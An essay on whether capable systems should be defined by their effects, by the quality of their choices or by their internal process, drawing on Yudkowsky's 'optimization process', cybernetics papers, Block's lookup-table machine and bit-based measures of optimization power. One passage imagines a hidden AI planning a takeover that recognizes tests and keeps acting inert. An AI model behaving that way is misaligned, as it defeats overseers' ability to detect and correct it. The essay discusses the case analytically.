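# Intelligence or optimization process: defining capable systems by how they work or by what they do to the world

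## The two terms and how the dispute over them arose

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence need a name for a system that is very good at getting results. Many call it an intelligence. Others, following the American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, call it an optimization process, meaning any process, with or without a mind, that brings about outcomes ranking high in some ordering. Natural selection is the standard example, since it has no mind but has filled the world with organisms that are good at reproducing. Writers who prefer one name or the other usually have a definition in mind, and the definitions do not cover the same systems.

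Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has the ability to select strong moves, and the effect is that its side wins far more often than it would with an ordinary player in its place. The ability and the effect go together as long as the machine is playing. But if the operator who moves the pieces for it walks away and lets the clock run, Deep Blue will still select strong moves while its side loses. Anyone who uses "intelligence" to mean that ability will consider the machine as intelligent as before, while anyone who judges it by what happens on the board will see no achievement.

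This matters little in chess, but it matters more for a machine that could do damage. A warning about such a machine is partly a claim about what it can do and partly a claim about what it will do, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for the other. Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* (2008) describes the concept of a powerful optimization process as "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He argued that refusing to call a machine really intelligent would not help if it wiped out humanity.

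### The basic concepts

An outcome is a way things can turn out, such as the final position of a chess game, a state of the world, or the world's whole history. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better. In chess, a win ranks above a draw and a draw above a loss. The system itself need not contain the ranking. Observers can attribute one to natural selection, with efficient replicators at the top, although natural selection has nowhere to store it. The rule of thumb in *Optimization* is to attribute a ranking to a process, and treat it as optimizing, when its goals are a better guide to what will happen than its exact internal state. Deep Blue's opponent can predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves. To predict where the balls on a billiard table will stop, one normally has to work out each collision.

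A policy is the rule, however implemented, that maps what a system observes to what it does. A chess player's policy specifies a move for every position. Search means generating or comparing candidate solutions and keeping those that score better on some criterion, called the objective. In an example from *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, an alien offers humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would then ask how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces a great many. The number of paperclips is the objective, and looking for a better policy is the search.

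Two systems can have the same policy even if only one of them searches. An impossibly large table that listed Deep Blue's reply to every position would have Deep Blue's policy, but during a game it would only look up moves. A system's internal objective can also differ from the preference ordering that observers attribute to it. Observers might say that Deep Blue preferred winning, but its search scored positions by features such as material and the king's safety, which are stand-ins for winning.

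A bit is one halving of a set of possibilities. Picking the one winning move out of 32 legal moves takes five halvings, or five bits, and 20 bits is enough to pick out one possibility in about a million. Bits measure optimization power, which is how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved.

### Where "optimization process" came from

Yudkowsky described how he arrived at the term "optimization process" in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, an autobiographical essay of 25 September 2008. He warned that he was unsure of the order of events, or even the year, but he placed the idea some time after a paper on general intelligence that he had drafted in 2002. He probably had the idea before 2008.

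In 2002, by his account, Yudkowsky was thinking about the contrast between natural selection, which is blind and has to try everything out in reality, and human intelligence, which has foresight and can try things out in imagination. When a reader named Emil Gilliam remarked that his ideas about AI stayed close to his ideas about the human mind, Yudkowsky answered that a completely alien design would probably be too difficult for human engineers. He later came to see this answer as an excuse, writing that people who do not understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

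The third case came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The plot depended on something like an "outcome pump", an imagined device that forces a chosen outcome to happen. The device is a physical effect that works across time, and it neither thinks nor evolves. If C has to happen, then B, which leads to C, has to happen first, and so does A, which leads to B. For example, if the device makes it certain that a letter will lie on a particular desk on Friday, somebody must have written the letter and then carried it there, although no part of the device ever represented a letter or planned a delivery.

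After adding a third case to the two he had contrasted, he asked what all three had in common, and his answer was that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". That answer depended largely on the cases he chose. Natural selection has no foresight and the outcome pump performs no computation, so a definition that covers both, and human beings as well, cannot require a mind, a plan or a represented goal and has to be based on effects on the world.

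This suited Yudkowsky, because he distrusted talk of goals. The AI researcher Shane Legg had collected 71 definitions of intelligence, and Yudkowsky observed that many definitions by AI researchers refer to solving problems or achieving goals. He considered a goal a mentalistic notion, because electrons have none and people who imagine a goal also imagine somebody who wants it. They then ask whether a machine would be wise enough to judge its own goals, or would realize that its programmers had meant something else, questions that nobody is tempted to ask about an outcome pump.

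Yudkowsky had two reasons for saying "process" and not simply "optimizer". One was that he wanted to describe natural selection. The other came up in the comments under *Optimization*, where a reader objected that a car-maker's success depends on the society around him. The reader might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he would probably get no further than a litter. Yudkowsky agreed, and replied that this was part of why he had chosen the word. Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. That seems right, but it raises a problem he did not address in his reply. If a whole economy produces the effect, we can infer little from it about how capable any one member of that economy is.

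Yudkowsky kept the older word, "intelligence", and in the same essay defined it as efficient optimization, meaning results relative to the resources used. By this standard evolution is stupid because it needed a global ecosystem and vast stretches of time, even though human engineers cannot yet build a butterfly.

*My Naturalistic Awakening* also sketches a mechanism in which sensory information comes in, motor instructions go out, and between them are a model of what each action would lead to and a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). Commenters objected at once. Roko argued that his own mind did not work like that, and so not every mind is an optimization process. Shane thought it more accurate to say the reverse, that some optimization processes do not deserve the name "mind".

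Roko then described a program that switches a tiny world between state A and state B forever, as an example of something that maximizes nothing. Shane pointed out that it does maximize something if the alternation ranks highest. Roko answered that he had meant rankings of single states, and that if one may rank whole histories, every agent trivially counts as a maximizer. Yudkowsky said that he did not regard humans as maximizers of expected utility and that not all minds are good optimizers. But his essay had introduced a term defined by effects and, a few paragraphs later, described it as a particular kind of machinery, and Roko was objecting to the machinery.

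### The exchange of 2012

The question of the name came up again in 2012 on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had founded. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had opened a thread called *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*. The thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. The journal *Minds and Machines* had accepted Bostrom's paper, and Armstrong wanted material for a companion piece. He asked for the strongest arguments on either side that would suit a philosopher who believes in objective moral truths.

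One commenter replied by describing a conversation he had had several times. Someone says that a smart machine would surely be able to tell right from wrong. He asks them to forget the word "intelligence" and picture a machine that goes through all possible actions and mechanically takes the one leading to the most paperclips. They object that such a machine would not be truly intelligent but, when pressed, concede that it could still be very dangerous because it is so efficient. Matt_Simpson suggested that people should perhaps say "outcome pump" instead of "AI". Paul Crowley ("ciphergoth" elsewhere in the thread) offered "a really powerful optimization process". Will_Newsome replied that the new name assumed the conclusion it was supposed to support.

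In the argument that followed, one participant explained why he had started saying "optimizer". He was fairly confident that all intelligences are optimizers, but not at all sure of the reverse. He realized that he believed much of what he wanted to say about intelligences of optimizers in general, so he used the broader word.

The word "optimizer" made a commenter called Dmytry think of a program that improves an aircraft wing by running an enormous number of trials in a fluid simulator. He thought people then slid from thinking about that program to thinking about a machine that improves real wings, which cannot run all those trials and needs a model of the world. The other participant said this association would never have occurred to him, and asked which label Dmytry preferred for "a process that modifies its environment to more effectively achieve a pre-determined result".

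The question made matters worse, because Dmytry took the phrase for a definition of intelligence and attacked it as one. He argued that neither evolution nor mankind has a result laid down in advance, and that programs that design circuits do not act on the environment. In his view, only the frightening AI of the risk literature and its friendly counterpart would fit the definition. The other participant replied that he had not offered a definition of intelligence.

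He then asked what he should observe to decide whether an unknown thing is intelligent, whether it is mold in his refrigerator, a neighbour's child, a pile of rocks or something on an alien planet. Dmytry answered that observing strong optimization would not be enough to show intelligence, since a thermostat with a powerful heater and cooler also optimizes strongly. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems, by which he meant choosing a course of action from a giant space of possible courses according to some criterion. He added that "optimization process" suggests a strong effect on the environment, but an agent that aims partly to leave things as they are could be very intelligent while changing little.

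The other participant summarized Dmytry's view as a preference for internal operations over effects. Dmytry disagreed, saying that internal operation "shouldn't really be very relevant in theory", though in practice something that sits there doing nothing might be an inert brick or might be making plans. He added that people who argue over definitions are nearly always trying to steer towards a conclusion they already hold. The other participant, who had been trying to understand him, took offence and left.

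### Three definitions behind the two words

The two men were partly just irritated with each other. But the summary also failed for a reason that had nothing to do with temper. It offered Dmytry a choice between what a system does to its surroundings and what goes on inside it, and his definition concerns neither. It concerns how good the selected course of action is. A system can select well without anyone carrying out what it selects, and it can select well by any computation whatever. The dispute therefore involves three kinds of definition:

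- Under a **definition by effects**, only what happens to the environment when the system is present counts. Yudkowsky's squeezing of the future is of this kind. A later essay, *The ground of optimization*, applies the idea to physical systems in general: an optimizing system is one that evolves towards a target region of its possible states, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley.
- Under a **definition by quality of choice**, what counts is how well the actions a system selects score on a criterion, whatever computation selects them.
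- Under a **definition by internal process**, the system has to perform a particular computation, such as a search guided by a represented objective.

Applied to the cases above, they disagree about nearly everything except a chess computer in ordinary use.

| System | By effects | By quality of choice | By internal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, playing | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Deep Blue, with nobody making its moves | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
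| A table of Deep Blue's moves, playing | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Natural selection | Counts | Doubtful | Does not count |
| Outcome pump | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |

Natural selection is hard to classify. It is a search, because it generates variants and retains some of them, but nothing in it represents an objective. It is also unclear what would be choosing an action, or what observation the choice would be based on.

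The claim that all intelligences are optimizers also depends on which of the table's definitions are used. If quality of choice defines "intelligence" and effects define "optimizer", Deep Blue with nobody making its moves is a counterexample. If quality of choice defines both words, the claim is trivially true. The participant who made the claim was fairly confident of it but never said which definitions he had in mind.

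Dmytry was also inconsistent. He defined "intelligence" by quality of choice and objected to "optimization process" because of what it implies about effects. But earlier in the same exchange he had proposed keeping "optimization process" for systems whose programmers had written them as one, which is a test of how a system works internally.

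## Arguments from cases: can purpose and intelligence be judged from outside?

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow proposed classifying things by what they visibly do and ignoring how they work inside. They were trying to answer a question about purpose, similar to the one Dmytry and his opponent argued over nearly seventy years later about what to look for in an unknown thing. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the predictor was meant to forecast from tracking data where an aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

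### Purpose as something an observer can see

The 1943 paper defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. This covers almost everything, so the paper divides behaviour into narrower classes. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone's motion is not active. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the object keeps correcting its movement according to its remaining distance from the goal.

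A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense, but a roulette wheel, which is designed to have no purpose, is not. Clocks and guns have uses but aren't purposeful, since a clock's hands are not moving toward any final condition and anyone can fire a gun at random. A snake striking at a frog has a goal, but the strike is probably too fast for the snake's eyes to correct it, so the paper classes it as purposeful without feedback.

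The paper uses feedback to define only the teleological kind of purposeful behaviour. Whether behaviour is purposeful at all depends on how an observer may reasonably interpret it, so the common summary that the paper defines purpose by feedback is not quite right. The paper blurs this distinction by adding that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because signals from the goal have to arrive at some time. In the snake's case, they arrive before the strike. The paper also concedes that its definition of purposeful behaviour is so vague as to be "operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept because it is useful.

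Watching a torpedo hit a ship may not reveal whether it is a homing torpedo. Suppose a crew fires a well-aimed ordinary torpedo at one anchored ship and a homing torpedo at another. Both run straight and hit. The difference appears only if a ship moves, because the homing torpedo turns to follow it and the ordinary one does not. So even a test based only on outward behavior depends on what the object would do in circumstances that may not arise. Philosophers call this kind of standing readiness a disposition.

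### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly all of this. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that, under the definition he was criticizing, a still object, such as a boulder in a stream, exhibits behaviour whenever the things around it move. This is a fair but limited complaint about the wording, because the boulder supplies no energy and so is excluded at the next division.

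His remark about "correlation" matters more. The 1943 paper uses the word once, in the definition of a goal, and never explains it, so Taylor took it to mean only that two things are related to each other in some way. But everything that stops moving is related to something in some way. A clockwork toy that runs down in the middle of the floor stops at a definite distance from the wall, and nobody thinks that was its goal. Taylor doubted that one could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Roko and Shane ran into the same difficulty with the program that switches between two states.

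Goals that don't exist also pose a problem. Someone who searches the house for keys he left at the office is acting purposefully, even though no signal from the keys reaches him and his search can't succeed.

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply in the same issue as Taylor's attack, followed by a rejoinder from Taylor. The two remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper, and they complained that he had offered no account of purpose himself. One of their cases, quoted in *The Things We Do*, is a car pursuing a man. A bystander who sees the car swerve each time the man changes direction will conclude that it is after him, without knowing anything about the driver. But the case also fits Taylor's view, because the car has a driver and the bystander may be inferring what the driver wants.

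Taylor accepted the complaint and supplied an account based on desire and belief. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. He also observed that people can tell what they are trying to do without watching their own behaviour. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had provisionally offered a similar definition in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), in which an action has a purpose when it is determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation. Both definitions rely on an internal process, but neither requires any particular machinery.

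The 1943 paper seems better as a guide to testing for purpose than as a definition of it. Varying the circumstances rules out the clockwork toy, which stops in a different place if it starts in a different place, whereas a homing torpedo converges on the ship from many starting points. That answers much of the complaint about "correlation", but it doesn't resolve the case of the man looking for his keys. An observer who follows him from room to room could work out that he is searching, but would be attributing to him a false belief about where the keys are, which is Taylor's kind of explanation.

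### Ashby's selection

A homing torpedo has a goal, but few people would call it clever. In a 1956 textbook, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby suggested that solving a problem comes down to selecting the right thing from a range of candidates, such as chess moves or exam answers, and that intellectual power may therefore be the same thing as power of appropriate selection. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence*, an entry in an online dictionary of cybernetics, still gives "appropriate selection" as Ashby's definition.

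Defining intelligence as appropriate selection is attractive because selection can be measured. Ashby measured it in bits, the unit information theory uses for messages, so a device that reduces 1,024 candidates to eight has made seven bits of selection. A random draw can narrow the range just as far, so the device's selection must also be appropriate to a degree better than chance. This requires information about which candidates are good. An introductory note to *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) adds the condition that a highly intelligent device uses its information efficiently.

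This definition is based on quality of choice. Yudkowsky's bits of optimization power count possible outcomes, whereas Ashby's bits count candidates, so a correct answer is just as well selected if nobody acts on it. In his paper on amplifiers, Ashby observed that machines had far exceeded human muscles for over a century, and he thought other machines could do the same for the brain.

The information used to select an action has to come from somewhere, which makes it harder to say who did the selecting. The dictionary entry *Intelligence Amplification* on Principia Cybernetica Web contrasts two chess computers. In one, a programmer has explicitly specified all the good moves, so the computer can be no better than the programmer. The other works out more alternatives than the programmer could and learns from its successes and failures, so it can surpass the programmer. A single good move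 isn't enough to tell the two computers apart, because either could have made it.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block used the machine that holds stored answers to argue against judging intelligence from outside at all. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being brighter than someone else.

He starts with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine for a set time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. This has an obvious weakness as a definition of intelligence, because judges are gullible. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

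Block therefore improves the definition before attacking it. He removes the judge and grants his opponents that a "sensible" reply can be defined in terms of behaviour alone. He also replaces dispositions with capacities, because a paralysed person and a clever person determined to seem stupid both have the capacity to reply sensibly but are not disposed to. On the improved definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

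He then describes a machine that satisfies it:

1. There are only so many strings of letters that two people can type in an hour, so the number of possible conversations of that length is finite, though enormous.
2. A very large team of programmers picks out every conversation in which one party's side is sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
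3. They record all of these on tape.
4. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, takes one at random and types out its second sentence, B.
5. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, takes one and types out its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

In a simpler version, the programmers store one reply to each possible remark at each point, so the conversations form a branching tree. In both versions the machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, so it has the capacity that was supposed to be intelligence. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because they process information differently. He calls this doctrine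 psychologism.

Under psychologism, a being can be intelligent without thinking as humans do. If Martians wrote good journal articles and made enjoyable films, and their psychology then turned out to differ from ours, Block would think it crude chauvinism to stop calling them intelligent. He rules out at least one kind of processing and leaves the rest open. His argument also extends beyond typed conversation. Sense organs that rounded off their inputs finely enough would work as well as ours, and would receive only a finite number of possible stimuli in a given time, so a team could in principle tabulate all of a person's behaviour and install the table in a robot.

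The machine is like the table of Deep Blue's moves, but for conversation instead of chess. Again, only a definition by internal process excludes it, unless we add the efficiency condition to Ashby's definition.

### The replies to Block

Block explains the toaster verdict by saying that all the machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. A critic could say the same of any computer. Block answers that a machine with built-in methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do whatever their parents contributed. But if his machine produces a clever pun, one of the programmers literally thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and whose brilliant chess is therefore no evidence that he is brilliant.

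Yet Block's argument depends little on the programmers. He says in a footnote that if the same table had arisen by cosmic accident, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. This helps answer the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, who agrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its internal processes. He compares it to a suitor reciting romantic poetry that someone else whispers to him. Nobody supplies the accidental table's replies, so Ben-Yami would need to find the fault in the replies themselves, and Block has stipulated that they are the ones a sensible person would give.

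Block's machine would also have to be enormous. He assumes, arbitrarily by his own admission, that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. A conversation of a hundred sentences then gives 10^1,500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) made a more careful estimate in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Even if the judge has to use mostly common words and can type no more than 500 characters at a time, he counts about 3.3 × 10^367 possible remarks at each turn. By comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 2 × 10^185 in the smallest units that physicists use. For fifty exchanges, McDermott estimates that the whole tree of possible conversations has about 10^17,500 nodes. His own figures multiply out to 10^18,350, but either total is far larger than the number of those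 units in the observable universe.

Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible. His opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, and if that claim is true, it must also hold for machines that are physically impossible. This seems correct, so pointing to the size of the table does not defend the definition.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them predicts what it does, suggested amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block regards this as conceding the argument, since the amendment puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also thinks it is ambiguous. If an intelligent system only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, some version of his machine might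 qualify, but if it has to avoid that growth altogether, human beings might not.

In his main objection, McDermott doubts the toaster verdict itself, and he starts from how the table was filled. If an actor answered the judge live in the character of Aunt Bertha, everyone would call that cheating. Instead, 10^367 actors could each record in advance a reply to one possible remark, then a larger crowd could work two remarks ahead, and so on until actors have recorded the whole tree before the judge sits down. McDermott finds no point at which the judge stops communicating with the actors and starts communicating with a machine, so he disqualifies any table that people have filled by acting out the conversations.

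But McDermott thinks a table could come about in another way. Suppose cognitive science produces a program that models a person's mind well enough to converse for an hour. Because the time and the range of inputs are limited, the program can pass through only a finite number of states, and it will almost certainly never repeat one. A diagram of all these states, with an arrow for each input, is a tree that holds one reply to every possible remark, which is what Block described. Automatic rules for rewriting programs could turn the model into the table without anyone thinking up the replies. McDermott sees no reason to credit the program with beliefs and deny them to the rewritten version, which behaves identically and differs mainly in running for a shorter time.

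A defender of Block could use the example of the actors to answer this argument. If a recording of actors only passes on their thinking with a delay, perhaps a table derived from a thinking program only passes on the program's thinking. And if the program never ran, because rewriting rules alone produced the table, it is not obvious that any thinking took place. Even so, McDermott weakens the toaster comparison. It seems less natural when one thinks of the table, which has more entries than the universe has room for, rather than the small device that looks up the next line.

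### The brick and the planner

In Block's case, a system shows all the outward behaviour of intelligence, and the question is whether it is intelligent. Dmytry's 2012 remark about a thing that just sits there concerns the opposite situation, in which a system may be intelligent but shows no outward sign of it. He had two cases in mind. One is a brick of computronium (an imagined material all of whose matter computes) that houses a simulated society whose members have decided that nothing exists outside the brick. The other is a brick in orbit that is plotting to take over the world but has not yet acted. It is safe there and in no hurry, and it may wait another million years.

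An ordinary brick, the brick with the society in it and the planner have so far had no effect on their surroundings, so a definition based only on past effects treats them alike. This looks like a serious fault, since only the planner is a threat. The natural repair is to count what a system is disposed to do as well, as was already necessary for the torpedo.

In principle, the repair works for the planner. It would act in some circumstances, such as when the moment it is waiting for arrives, and no comparable circumstances exist for an ordinary brick. One could instead count effects over the whole of history, since the takeover will eventually appear there, but that is little use to anyone who has to decide what to do about the object now. The disposition is hard to detect, however. An engineer who suspects that a torpedo homes on its target can move the target. Someone who suspects the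 planner would have to offer it something that looked like a real opportunity, and if it recognized the test, it would go on behaving like a brick. Block mentions in passing a machine of this type, which does not act intelligently because its programmers have made it believe that doing so is against its interests. So the disposition may be real even if every test from outside comes back negative.

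The brick with the society inside it is a harder case for a definition by effects, because its inhabitants do not respond to anything that happens outside. The brick has no disposition to affect the world, so even a definition that counts dispositions does not distinguish it from an ordinary brick.

The brick may have a capacity in Block's sense. A description of a disposition lists inputs and the outputs that would follow, while a description of a capacity also lists the internal states in which those inputs would produce those outputs. If the inhabitants changed their minds and somebody connected the brick to a radio, they might do a great deal. But an ordinary brick would also do a great deal if somebody rebuilt it as a computer, so there has to be a limit on which changes one may imagine, to separate the capacities something has from those it might have had. Block discusses this in a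 footnote about Jimmy Carter. Surgeons could conceivably have given Carter a womb, but nobody would say he therefore has the capacity to bear children.

Whether a change preserves a brick's organization or replaces it depends on what is inside. If a brick contains a society, its inhabitants can change their minds and leave most of that organization as it was, while turning an ordinary brick's clay into a computer replaces it. Nobody could distinguish these two kinds of change from outside. Counting capacities therefore separates the brick with the society from the ordinary one, but it also makes the definition by effects partly a definition by internal process.

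Someone who cares only about effects might reject the repair and say that if nothing outside will ever make the brick act, it is not an optimization process, whatever its inhabitants are thinking. This position is consistent, but it requires being sure that the inhabitants will never change their minds, and the outside of the brick provides no evidence of that.

Appealing to dispositions does not help with Block's own case, because his machine matches a sensible person in what it would say as well as in what it does say, for as long as its table of replies lasts. A table made for an hour has no reply for the sixty-first minute, and a judge who kept going would notice. Block answers that people run out too, since no human being could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. An opponent who replies that people could go on forever if not for death and failing memory has started to theorize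 about mechanisms inside the head.

### What a case can settle

A single case can refute a definition of a concept. Block says that if a definition of "life" implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a better one. In the same way, one unintelligent machine with every outward capacity of an intelligent being would refute the claim that intelligence is such a capacity, even if nobody could ever build it. But the refutation depends on judging the case correctly, and people's judgments can change with how the case is described. Block had earlier described a robot controlled by an army of people, each doing one small part of the job, and thought that it plainly had no mind. The philosopher William Lycan replied that somebody shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing inside a real brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might think that the brain's owner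 had no mind either. Block admitted that this changes one's intuition about such cases. He believed that the lookup machine was a safer example because he could trace the intuition to the extreme simplicity of the processing. McDermott's rewritten program challenges that explanation.

A case also has no force against a definition chosen for a purpose. Yudkowsky chose "optimization process" to cover mindless cases, so an optimization process that doesn't think is just another example of what he meant. Block's argument does apply to anyone who infers "it thinks" from "it optimizes powerfully", or who uses the two words as if they always applied to the same things.

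An imagined case also cannot show how often ability and outward behaviour fail to match in practice. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defended Turing by arguing that he claimed only that a machine which does well in the test thinks in the actual world, where no complete lookup table of conversations can exist. McDermott could not see what difference the possible worlds make, but restricting the claim to the actual world does change what an observer can infer. Since a complete table will not fit into the universe, anything that converses sensibly for an hour, whatever the judge types, must be using a more compact method than looking up whole conversations, and an observer can infer this without opening it.

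## Measuring optimization by its effects

A definition by effects is of limited use if it only separates things that optimize from things that don't. A thermostat, a chess champion and natural selection all bring about outcomes that would be unlikely without them, but most people would say they do so to very different degrees. Yudkowsky proposed a scale for the degree of optimization, first in *Optimization* and more fully a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

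### The formula

The measure needs a preference ordering and a way of counting outcomes. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and takes the negative base-two logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ possible outcomes)

A system that reaches the second best of eight outcomes has landed in the top quarter, which is worth two bits. The best outcome would be worth three bits and the worst would be worth none. Yudkowsky took the logarithm because the shares soon become too small to handle. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let the scores of unrelated tasks be added. Landing in the top half on one task (one bit) and the top eighth on another (three bits) means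 hitting one combination in 16, which is worth four bits.

Suppose a room could end up at any of 40 equally likely temperatures, one degree apart, and a thermostat holds it within one degree of a target. If temperatures are ranked by their closeness to the target, three of the 40 are at least as good as a result one degree off, so the thermostat scores log₂(40/3), or about 3.7 bits. Hitting the target exactly would score about 5.3 bits. Ashby's measure of selection would give the same figures for picking the right settings on a dial that isn't connected to anything.

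Yudkowsky also treated the score as evidence. It expresses how surprising an outcome would be to someone who believed no optimization process was present, so a high score should make that person doubt the belief. A commenter noticed that this leaves out how probable the outcome would be if an optimizer were present, an omission statisticians know from the misuse of p-values. Chance alone would match a ten-bit outcome only once in 1,024 attempts. But if any optimizer that might be present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a ten-bit outcome is evidence that there wasn't one.

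The observer also has to fix the preference ordering before scoring the outcome. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so an observer who sees the sequence and then decides that some mind wanted exactly that one can credit 30 bits of optimization to a mind that does not exist. To prevent this, Yudkowsky counts the bits needed to describe the supposed preference against the score. If describing the preference takes as many bits as listing the tosses, supposing a mind gains the observer nothing.

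### What would have happened anyway

The thermostat's score of 3.7 bits depends on what we assume the room's temperature would be without it. If an unheated room would be in the same three-degree band half the time, the same thermostat behavior counts as only one bit of optimization.

Giving every conceivable outcome equal weight does not avoid the problem. One commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) imagined a list containing one outcome in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a vast number in which they break, each in a different way. Anything that preferred the first outcome would get an enormous score without doing anything. So a probability distribution has to replace the count, and the formula becomes −log₂ of the probability that things would have turned out at least as well by default. Yudkowsky had already written of outcomes "in the absence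 of optimization", and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made the default distribution an explicit part of the definition.

The default is much harder to define. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Alex Altair asked what it means to describe the world without the optimization process. Perhaps the matter that makes it up is gone, or perhaps it is there but inactive, in which case somebody has to decide what counts as inaction. Or perhaps the process never existed. Altair found this easier to imagine for an AI in a box than for evolution or a forest fire. Removing evolution from Earth's history leaves no organisms whose fitness one could compare.

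Commenters on mattmacdermott's essay disagreed about whether such a baseline is a fact about the world. Garrett Baker objected that the score depends on what the observer doesn't know, so to somebody who knew everything, nothing would be an optimizer. Another commenter gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its owner thinks the room would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot's tidying counts as 11 bits of optimization. The commenter argued that these bits measure the difference between the world with the robot and the world without it, not ignorance about the robot. Anyone who dislikes talk of imaginary worlds, the commenter added, can set up the same messy room twice, put the robot in only once, and compare the results.

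That seems right for robots in rooms, but it is only practical for low scores. Finding by experiment that a room tidies itself once in 2,048 times would take several thousand rooms, and confirming a score of 100 bits would take more than 10^30. High scores therefore come from a model of what would have happened, and they are only as good as the model. Another commenter thought that finding the right default distribution was more or less the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so it should score more bits in the desert, but knowing that the default probability is lower there requires already knowing which things are hard to do where.

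### Small targets and large changes

The formula shows how far Dmytry was right to complain that "optimization process" suggests a strong effect on the environment. If an agent wants nothing to change, and there was a 0.9 probability that nothing would have changed without it, its success scores only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The agent may be very capable and prepared for many threats that never came, but it scores low because its goal was very likely to come about anyway.

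Suppose a robot has to replace one faulty part on a crowded circuit board without disturbing anything else. Random movements of its arm would lead to any of 2^20 equally likely results, and in only one of them is the new part in place and everything else untouched. If the robot achieves that result, it scores 20 bits, though the board might look the same at a glance. A robot that does the job with less disturbance than a clumsier one reaches a higher-ranked outcome, so it scores more bits while changing less. The formula measures how small the target is rather than how much changes, so Dmytry's objection applies to what the phrase suggests, and to his agent in a quiet world, but not to low-impact agents in general.

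A low score can also accompany a large effect. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the right setting counts as one bit of optimization. A machine built to put out a candle, where a draught would have done so half the time, also scores one bit, even if it floods the valley in the process. The score therefore doesn't measure the size of a system's effects, and judging how dangerous the system is requires looking at what else happened on the way to the target.

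### Difficulty, cost and physical means

Most of the early objections came from readers who expected a measure of cleverness. A commenter named David compared a program that climbs to the top of a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a mountain range. If the two landscapes are the same size, both programs score the same number of bits, although the second task is harder. Yudkowsky replied that David was trying to measure effort, which depends on the observer. He added that, by David's reasoning, playing checkers no longer took any optimization power, because a program had recently been shown to play it perfectly. Some readers thought he was endorsing that conclusion, so he explained that he considered the program the most powerful optimizer possible for checkers, though not necessarily the most efficient.

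Shane Legg had made a similar objection in a comment on *Optimization*. A tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a modest space can be practically impossible to find if nothing indicates where it is. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point closest to zero. Adding dimensions or widening the range raises the number of bits without limit, but the answer stays obvious.

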